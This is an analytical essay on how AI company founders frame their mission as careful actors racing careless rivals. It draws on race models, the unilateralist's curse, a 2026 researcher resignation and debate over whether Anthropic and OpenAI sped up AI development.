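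Barkett borrows the idea of a "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared picture of a good future that science will supposedly deliver. Such a picture also suggests who should be in charge of getting there, without anyone having to argue for it. Scholars first used the idea to study how governments promoted technologies such as nuclear power.

The two texts are Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, from September 2024, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published the next month and about ten times as long. Barkett read them closely, looking at what particular words and omissions accomplish, and found four moves in both:

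1. The writer disclaims the role of prophet, then takes it up. Amodei criticizes AI leaders who sound like prophets leading people to salvation, then predicts the defeat of most diseases and a doubled human lifespan.
2. The writer treats AGI as the next step in history. Altman moves from the Stone Age to the "Intelligence Age", and sums up years of disputed research and investment as "deep learning worked".
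3. The writer concedes a risk but does not let it change the conclusion. Altman admits that the story won't be entirely positive, then turns in the same sentence to the "tremendous" benefits.
4. The writer makes the company seem necessary without presenting it as a business. Neither essay mentions competitors or revenue, and "we" can mean humanity in one place and the company in another.

Barkett does not take the resemblance between Altman and Amodei as evidence of bad faith. They run competing companies with different cultures and have good reason to sound different, so Barkett infers that they sound alike at least partly because they are in the same position. If so, replacing either man with someone more modest would not change the story much.

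Readers can check from the quotations that the two rivals wrote in similar ways, but two essays alone cannot show why. Suppose that four in five optimistic essays about technology make all four moves, whatever the writer's job. Two essays picked at random would then both make them 64% of the time. To rule out this explanation, Barkett would need similar essays by people without AI companies, such as academics or novelists, and the study includes none.

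A single reader also has a lot of freedom in deciding what counts as a match. Barkett's example of Altman disclaiming the prophet's role is the same sentence in which Altman concedes a risk, and Altman disclaims nothing in it. On a stricter reading, the essays share three moves.

Barkett also acknowledges that imitation, coordination and similar market pressures may explain part of the resemblance, and that the study does not test whether readers were persuaded. The claim covers only frontier companies that emphasize safety, address policymakers and say that civilization is at stake. This caution is sensible, but it makes the argument partly circular, since companies that already talk about the fate of civilization will naturally have leaders who write about it.

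Herbst instead counted the pronouns people used for AI. He took interviews with six people from before and after the summer of 2026 and had language models label what each pronoun referred to in 3,707 short passages, without knowing who was speaking or when. The four researchers called AI "they" about 40% of the time before the summer and 70% in September. Altman and Amodei called it "it" 95% of the time in their 2026 interviews. People's jobs may therefore affect how they talk about AI, though pronouns don't show how frightened someone is. Herbst also warns that Palisade had asked the researchers about extinction directly, which could explain some of the researchers' shift.

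The founders' own histories are a better test, because they made some of their statements before they had the position. Amodei fits Barkett's idea fairly well. As an employee, he hoped that labs would cooperate, but he argued that democracies had to win once he was running a company. Altman fits less well, because by the time he proposed OpenAI in 2015 he had already decided that nobody could stop AI.

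Working at a lab can also change what people believe. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* discusses David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in autumn 2026. He joined in 2023 sceptical of both AI triumphalism and doom, but after three years he could no longer dismiss warnings of catastrophe. The writer wondered whether he had absorbed his employer's assumptions. He may equally have seen things that outsiders had not, and his change of mind is consistent with either explanation.

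Some of the resemblance may come from selection. People who feared AI and concluded they should not build it did not found these companies, and employees who reach that conclusion tend to leave.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts.

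He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood the risks but believed that someone less careful would get there first if they did not. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that he called this a "hubristic gamble" and said it should not be decided in a company's internal chat. He wanted anyone trying to speed through the problem to be extremely confident that no safer path existed.

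Coxon believed his former colleagues were sincere. In a television interview excerpted by Grabien, he said their pleas for regulation were "completely genuine", but that they did not trust others to build AI safely and so felt they had to race. He had little to gain from defending them or from making Anthropic's technology sound powerful. Pearl (2026) reports in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* that his shares had not vested, so he would not profit if his warnings raised the company's value.

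Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI reliably do what people want (alignment science), replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also reports his belief that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

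Axios explained that inside a lab, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. Hubinger could not have calculated it the way an engineer calculates a jet engine's failure rate. But almost nobody would board a plane if its chief engineer guessed that it had a 10% chance of crashing. Hubinger's reply is hard to explain as marketing, because a company trying to attract investors does not usually want a senior scientist to announce that it has no plan for its product's worst danger.

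### Why sincerity is not enough

Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger, but Coxon quit and Hubinger stayed. So believing in the danger cannot by itself justify building AGI. The argument for building it also depends on what rivals would do, whether one company is safer than the others, and how much good it can do at the frontier. Someone who is sincerely afraid can still be wrong about all of these.

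Stanciuc concluded that the exchange revealed a trap rather than hypocrisy, because nobody believed they could stop alone without letting whoever was least worried take the lead. Irving thought the companies were less constrained. He told Reuters that they were "overplaying the extent to which this is a pure coordination problem", and SMARTmania reports his view that they could stop unilaterally. People inside the companies may sincerely feel trapped and still exaggerate how little choice they have.

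Down To Earth's *'We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans'* gives two reasons besides the race why the labs continue. Their leaders think that the benefits outweigh the risk, and that researchers cannot learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it. The first is a judgement about what risk everyone else should bear, and a founder's sincerity does not give him the right to make that judgement for them. The second is a technical claim that outsiders can examine.

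Founders are also poor judges of their own carefulness. Herbst thinks each chief executive sees himself as "the safe pair of hands". If so, all but one of them are wrong about who is safest, and readers can't tell from their sincerity which one is right. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, found more understanding and responsibility at Anthropic than at other labs. But he also met people there who expected to muddle through because they thought they were better at running things than "those other idiots".

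The desire to build the technology is a less flattering motive, but it can be just as sincere. Mallaby told Mounk that the founders were like everyone else, but more so, excited by a technology and scared of it at the same time. Mounk brought up Hinton's view, an allusion to Oppenheimer, that the thrill of discovery is almost impossible to resist. A scientist who badly wants to build something will find it easier to believe that building it is his duty.

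Sincerity matters for trust because outsiders cannot watch everything a company does, and a leader who fears catastrophe has a reason to be careful when nobody is checking. But sincerity can also lead him to accept more risk. If he believes that a rival's AGI would carry a 40% chance of catastrophe, he may feel obliged to build one with a 30% chance first. Someone who only wanted money might be easier to stop, since a large enough fine could change his mind.

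## Whether the story speeds up the race

A founder who fears that a careless rival will build AGI has a reason to hurry, and so does a rival who sees the founder hurrying. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), published two years before OpenAI was founded, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worked out how much this hurrying could reduce safety.

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

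Each team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity toward its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win would be as bad as a disaster.

### Two teams that know each other's strength

Suppose there are two teams, both know how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *d* to the second team, because that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore holds back as long as

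*s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

Armstrong and colleagues give the leader's safety level as *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is more than 1. If the leader takes more precautions than this, the second team will cut its own and overtake.

When the leader's capability lead is fixed at 0.2, the risk of disaster depends on enmity, meaning how much each team minds the other winning. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the risk is 80%. At 0.5, the safety level is 0.4 and the risk is 60%. At 0.2, the leader can take every precaution and the risk is zero.

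More competitors increase the risk. The figures below use the paper's formula for the average risk when all the teams know one another's capabilities. They assume that capabilities are spread evenly over a range as wide as the safety scale.

| Number of teams | Risk with enmity of 1 | Risk with enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 67% | 42% |
| Three | 75% | 53% |
| Five | 83% | 67% |

These numbers are useful for comparisons but not as forecasts, since nobody can measure a company's enmity or rate its precautions from 0 to 1. Increasing the number of teams from two to five cancels the benefit of halving their enmity from 1 to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues found that a larger field can be safer in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against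 many others.

They also found, to their surprise, that knowing about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Two teams with an enmity of 1 run a 50% risk if neither knows anybody's capability, even its own, and a 67% risk if each knows both. OpenAI reportedly rushed to release ChatGPT after hearing a rumour about Anthropic's chatbot, which fits this result. But secrecy is a doubtful remedy, because it also makes it harder for teams to build enough trust to reach an agreement.

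### What distrust does to the leader

The "good guys" story raises enmity when it leads people to believe that only their own side should have AGI. Musk's emails about Hassabis and his "one mind to rule the world philosophy" place Musk near the top of the enmity scale, because he feared what DeepMind would do with a working AGI. Amodei's warnings about authoritarian states are similar. In its stop-and-assist clause, by contrast, OpenAI promised to treat a careful rival almost as if enmity were zero.

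Believing that a rival is careless is different from enmity, but a small change to the model shows that it can have the same effect. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.2, the leader can be completely safe. Now suppose the second team wrongly believes that the leader's precautions work only half as well as they do, while its own work perfectly. It then values a win by the leader at half of 0.8*s*, or 0.4*s*, just as if its enmity were 0.6. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety level to one third, which raises the risk of disaster from zero to 67% even though neither team is careless by nature.

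The low opinion of a rival may be right, however. In the model, teams neglect safety only because of competition, but a real company might neglect it even without competitors, and trusting such a company would not make it safer. The second team in the model also cannot win when capabilities are known, so a careful team that starts behind can only do harm. Anthropic started behind OpenAI and had overtaken it by late 2025. A fair test of the founders' argument must allow for a careful newcomer winning.

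### How often the newcomer has to win

Suppose again that a company working alone would run a 20% risk of catastrophe. A more careful newcomer would run a 10% risk, but pressure from it would raise the first company's risk to 25%. The newcomer's entry then lowers the total risk only if its chance of winning the race is more than one in three.

The answer is sensitive to the assumptions. The newcomer has to win more than half the time to lower the overall risk if pressure raises the first company's risk to 30%, or if pressure raises it only to 25% but the newcomer's own risk is 15%. If the newcomer is no more careful than the first company, its entry cannot lower the risk. A newcomer can still help without winning if the other company copies its precautions.

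A series of newcomers can make things worse even if each one thinks it is helping. Suppose the real risk is 20% with one company, 25% with two and 28% with three, whichever company wins, but each newcomer believes the risk would be only 10% if it won. The second company expects an even chance of winning, so it thinks that joining cuts the total risk from 20% to 17.5%. The third expects a one in three chance, so it thinks it is cutting the risk from 25% to 22%. Both founders can honestly say they joined to make AGI safer, but the real risk has risen from 20% to 28%. The third founder also has a better excuse than the second, because the second had already made the race worse before the third joined.

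### When anyone can go ahead

Selection may explain why the people who start such companies overrate them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered several people who can each do something that affects everybody, and who all want only what is best for everyone. Each honestly estimates whether the act would do more good than harm. Some estimates are too high and some too low, and the act happens if even one person's estimate is high enough.

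In their example, the act is harmful, with a true value of −1, and people's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the act is good. With four people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%, and with ten it is over 80%. The most optimistic member decides what happens, even though the group's average opinion may be sensible.

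One of their historical examples involves the Manhattan Project, the founders' favourite comparison. Hassabis and Altman both said they wanted a Manhattan Project for AI. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could set off a powerful chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which led to Britain's bomb project. He joined the Manhattan Project to keep the Germans from getting the bomb first, but later left after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

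The unilateralist's curse does not fit AI companies exactly, because Bostrom and colleagues assume that an act has the same value whoever does it, whereas the founders claimed that AGI would be better if they built it. But each founder still had to estimate how much safer a new company would be and how much it would speed up the others. Among the people who considered starting one, those with the most optimistic estimates were the most likely to go ahead. Researchers who thought it too dangerous could not stop them by staying out.

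Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should require a larger apparent benefit before they act. In one version of their model, two people should act only if the apparent benefit is more than 0.54 of a standard error, and four people only if it is more than about 1 standard error. So a founder who believes that his company would do slightly more good than harm should not start it. He could also ask the others and abide by their opinion. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed the dangers together. They resumed under agreed guidelines after a conference the following February.

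Deferring to the majority can suppress good ideas. The paper's example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against it. In AI, a rule like this might have discouraged Legg from talking about AGI in 2009, when many researchers avoided the word. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that if only those able to carry out a project can vote on it, the vote leaves out people who could have developed that ability but decided the project was a bad idea. A vote among the heads of today's AI companies would leave out such people.

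The same arithmetic makes a pause harder to achieve. If five companies must all agree to a pause that would be worthwhile, and each has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, there is a 58% chance that at least one will block it.

### Trust and the language of a race

OpenAI's own researchers saw the difficulty early. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, all then at OpenAI, argued that competition could lead AI companies to spend less on safety than they would like to. They listed five things that make cooperation more likely:

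- The companies trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if they all cooperate.
- A company that cooperates does not lose much if the others cheat.
- A company that cheats does not gain much.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

The founders' story helps with the last of these, because companies that believe it expect an AGI disaster to hurt everyone. But it makes most of the others harder. A company that believes the story also thinks that its rivals are untrustworthy and that whoever wins will decide the future, so being cheated looks disastrous and getting ahead looks very valuable.

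Askell and colleagues doubted that being first was always so valuable. A company that arrives later can use the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the regulations are clearer. They also thought that AI might be a race with no finishing line, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead instead of competing for one decisive prize. That description has fit the years since quite well, as the lead has passed from OpenAI to Anthropic. Speed still matters in such a race, particularly when the gap is small, but a company that falls a few months behind has not lost everything. Armstrong's model, which assumes a single winner, may therefore overstate how desperate the race has to be.

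People can also bring on a race by talking about one. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the risks of a race narrative from those of an actual race. It adds that the language also reflected real changes in strategy, as companies competed for a small pool of talented researchers and countries such as China announced that they wanted to lead the world in AI. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) discusses an earlier attempt by researchers to set a better example, the "Race Avoidance" principle that teams "should actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards."

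The founders had practical reasons to use the language anyway. Musk wanted OpenAI to announce $1 billion so that it would not sound hopeless compared with Google, and Anthropic told investors in 2023 that the companies leading in 2025 and 2026 might be impossible to catch. Such statements can bring in money and staff even if they are wrong, and a competitor who hears them has to consider raising more money.

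### The case for racing and the case against

Some people accept that a race is dangerous and still think their side should run it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out that view carefully before arguing against it. The paper mostly discusses countries, but much of the reasoning also applies to companies.

People who argue for racing assume that AGI is possible soon, that it would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, that it matters a great deal who this is, and that others are already racing or soon will be. They add that AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so waiting would delay these benefits, and that safety researchers need advanced models to study and, eventually, to help with the research. If AI starts to improve itself rapidly, even a short lead could become a very large one.

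Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply first that speed leaves less time for safety work. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Addressing some dangers also requires laws, treaties or new habits, and more powerful AI models cannot make legislatures deliberate much faster. Much safety research tests whether a model is dangerous, and the results are of little use to a company in too much of a hurry to stop.

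They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone. A slightly better AI might not be enough, and rivals could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre that runs it. They summarize the argument with payoffs to one side, which they revise as they go:

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Only you race | Both race | Only your rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
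| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner dominates | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the first two rows, racing is better for you whatever the rival does. In the last row, racing gains you nothing if the rival holds back, but it is better if the rival races (1 instead of 0). So if your choice had no effect on the rival's, even a small chance that the rival will race would make racing the better choice.

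The argument therefore depends on whether holding back makes the rival more likely to hold back too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it does, because a side that sees its rival racing will conclude that it must race as well. Suppose your rival will certainly race if you do. Racing then gives you a payoff of 1, and holding back gives you more if it lowers the chance that your rival races to less than two thirds. They warn against taking the exact payoffs seriously, but the example shows how much holding back would have to influence the rival. Anthropic had little influence on its rivals in 2022, when it held Claude back without telling anyone why. Agreements that both sides can check, and penalties for breaking them, would have more.

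They do not say what to do if a rival is certain to race regardless, because they think nobody faces such a rival. The companies' leaders usually talk as if they do face one.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race to superhuman AI also give reasons against it. If superhuman AI would give one country a decisive military advantage, and countries care above all about surviving, then a rival that is about to lose has a strong reason to attack. The same assumptions also suggest that a race could end with nobody in control of the AI, or with liberal democracy badly weakened in the winning country. Companies do not go to war with one another, but part of the argument still applies to them. The more powerful a founder expects AGI to be, the more reason they have to care who builds it, but also to avoid building it in a rush.

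In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung made a similar case about the United States and China. They judged that China did not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and urged the United States to avoid provoking China. They also noted that AI is much harder to count than missiles or planes, so the two countries could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

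### One careful company after another

OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and Musk's xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each new company added a competitor to the race without replacing the older one.

In June 2024, seven months after voting to dismiss Altman, Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" and intends to keep safety ahead of capabilities. According to *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026), the company raised $1 billion within four months and later reached a reported valuation of $32 billion. OpenAI had also announced $1 billion in funding in 2015, but received only a small part of it over the next few years.

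Safe Superintelligence has gone back to something like DeepMind's first plan, in which a small group of scientists works on AGI without the distraction of selling anything. It has no product, so it doesn't compete over release dates and may put less pressure on its rivals than Anthropic does. But it still hires scarce researchers and buys computers, and its investors presumably hope to get back the billions of dollars they have put in. DeepMind's founders also began with no products and ended up helping Google release products faster.

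Singh cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 "neolabs", new companies devoted mainly to AI research, which together raised $23 billion over two years. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. In DeepMind's early years, a forum user imagined that one AGI start-up's success could draw $450 million into similar projects over a decade. The neolabs raised about fifty times that amount in a fifth of the time.

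Not all neolabs tell the same story. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, says it wants to build AI that extends human will and judgement. Conjecture has worked on deliberately limited systems that reason in ways people can follow, which is closer to an alternative to the race than another entry in it. Some neolabs may even slow the leaders down by taking their best researchers. The count shows that the field has become crowded and well funded, but not how much of the money came because of the founders' warnings, since many investors were drawn by how much OpenAI and Anthropic were worth.

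### The charge against Anthropic's founders

Critics say that Anthropic's founders did more than almost anyone to show the industry how to build powerful language models while they were at OpenAI, and later said the resulting race made it necessary for them to compete.

Dario Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that Amodei wanted a language model good enough to discuss human values, so that people could train it with feedback. After GPT-2 raised worries about misuse, he argued that OpenAI should make its models bigger as fast as possible but not release them immediately. For GPT-3 he wanted to use all 10,000 of the advanced chips that Microsoft was supplying, when researchers considered a project with a few dozen chips large. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually.

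This was the responsible-actor argument applied inside one company. OpenAI would get well ahead, then use its lead to work on safety without rushing. It worked badly because OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020. Five months earlier, Amodei and at least three other future founders of Anthropic had published their research on scaling laws, from which everyone else could learn what to expect from larger models. Anthropic's later policy of generally not publishing such research was sensible, but the most important results were already public.

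According to Hao, DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3, and Jeff Dean urged Google's researchers to pool their computers for one giant model. Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. Chinese companies were also interested in GPT-3, but treated large models as one line of research among many. So the founders' work seems to have convinced researchers at other companies before the release of ChatGPT convinced the people who controlled the money.

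The scaling laws they had discovered also gave Anthropic's founders a reason to start the company quickly. One person who left OpenAI with Amodei told Hao that the laws meant each frontier model would cost more than the last, so anyone who wanted to start a competitor was "on a clock".

### Would somebody else have done it?

The first defence is that language models would have grown anyway. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, and had more computers than OpenAI. At OpenAI, Alec Radford had started the GPT series, and Sutskever, Brockman and Altman supported a larger model for their own reasons. OpenAI might well have built GPT-3 without Amodei, though perhaps later or smaller.

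Hao is more sceptical that anyone would have done it without OpenAI. She concludes that no other company, even in Silicon Valley, was willing to spend such sums on scaling before ChatGPT. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for something with no clear use. This is good evidence that the race would have started later, but we can't tell from it how much later. Researchers at Google and DeepMind were already asking for bigger models, and computing was getting cheaper, so OpenAI is more likely to have brought the race forward by a few years than by decades.

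Anthropic's own effect is harder to separate from OpenAI's. By 2021 the scaling results were public and OpenAI was selling GPT-3, so Anthropic's founders had a stronger case than OpenAI's founders did in 2015 that the race would go on without them. The clearest sign that Anthropic sped up the race is a report, based on anonymous sources, that it hastened ChatGPT's release by a few months. After that, Anthropic became one of the companies setting the pace. For example, OpenAI put more effort into its programming tool because Claude Code was popular. It would have had less reason to do so if Anthropic had stayed a small research group.

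A second defence is that going faster early could make progress smoother later. If companies had waited, the argument goes, chips would have kept improving, and someone could later have used them all at once to make a sudden and more dangerous jump. Paul Christiano, who worked with Amodei at OpenAI, has written that this effect seems in hindsight to have been real. He guessed that it did more good than all the extra safety work that slower progress would have allowed. But when AI companies buy more chips, manufacturers build more factories, so early growth can use up the surplus of chips and also help create a bigger one.

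The third defence is that safety researchers needed these models. Anthropic can point to some results, including its studies of what happens inside Claude. But safety research is often difficult to separate from work that makes a product better. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others published a method for training AI with human feedback. The method helps models do what people want, which is good for safety, and it also helped turn language models into assistants that people would pay for.

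A fair comparison has to count both the researchers a new company adds and the time it takes away, as some invented figures show. Suppose 100 safety researchers would have had ten years before AGI, or 1,000 years of work in total. If a new company raises their number to 150 but shortens the wait to seven years, the total rises slightly, to 1,050. If the wait falls to six years, the total drops to 900. In both cases governments lose three or four years for passing laws and negotiating with other countries, and extra researchers cannot replace that time. But access to stronger models might make each researcher's year more productive, so the faster path could still be better overall.

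Being at the front also gives a company influence over governments and competitors. Amodei's call to slow down in 2026 got more attention because he ran a leading company, and Anthropic's early safety policy probably encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write theirs. But racing for this influence is a net benefit only if the influence does more good than the speed does harm. A company that spends ten years reaching the front and then persuades everyone to slow down for six months may not have gained any time, because its racing may have sped up development by more than that.

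### What nobody can compare

Settling the argument would require knowing what would have happened without these companies. If OpenAI had never existed, Google might have kept large language models as a research project for years, or an executive might have changed his mind in 2021. If Amodei's group had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it more careful, or Altman might have ignored them. If they had left for universities or government, they might have won stronger laws, or nobody might have listened.

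Even if we knew that OpenAI and Anthropic had brought AGI forward by exactly three years, a critic would still have to show that those years would otherwise have been spent making it safe, and a defender would have to show that whoever led instead would have been worse. The most likely alternative leader is DeepMind under Google. Hassabis says he wanted to go slowly, but by 2018 he was already asking Alphabet's board for a sprint.

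Google's internal records from 2020 to 2022 would probably help more than any formal model. They could show whether the company was preparing to spend heavily on language models before ChatGPT appeared, and what it would have asked DeepMind to do if no competitor had forced it to hurry. No lawsuit has made those records public the way Musk's did for OpenAI.
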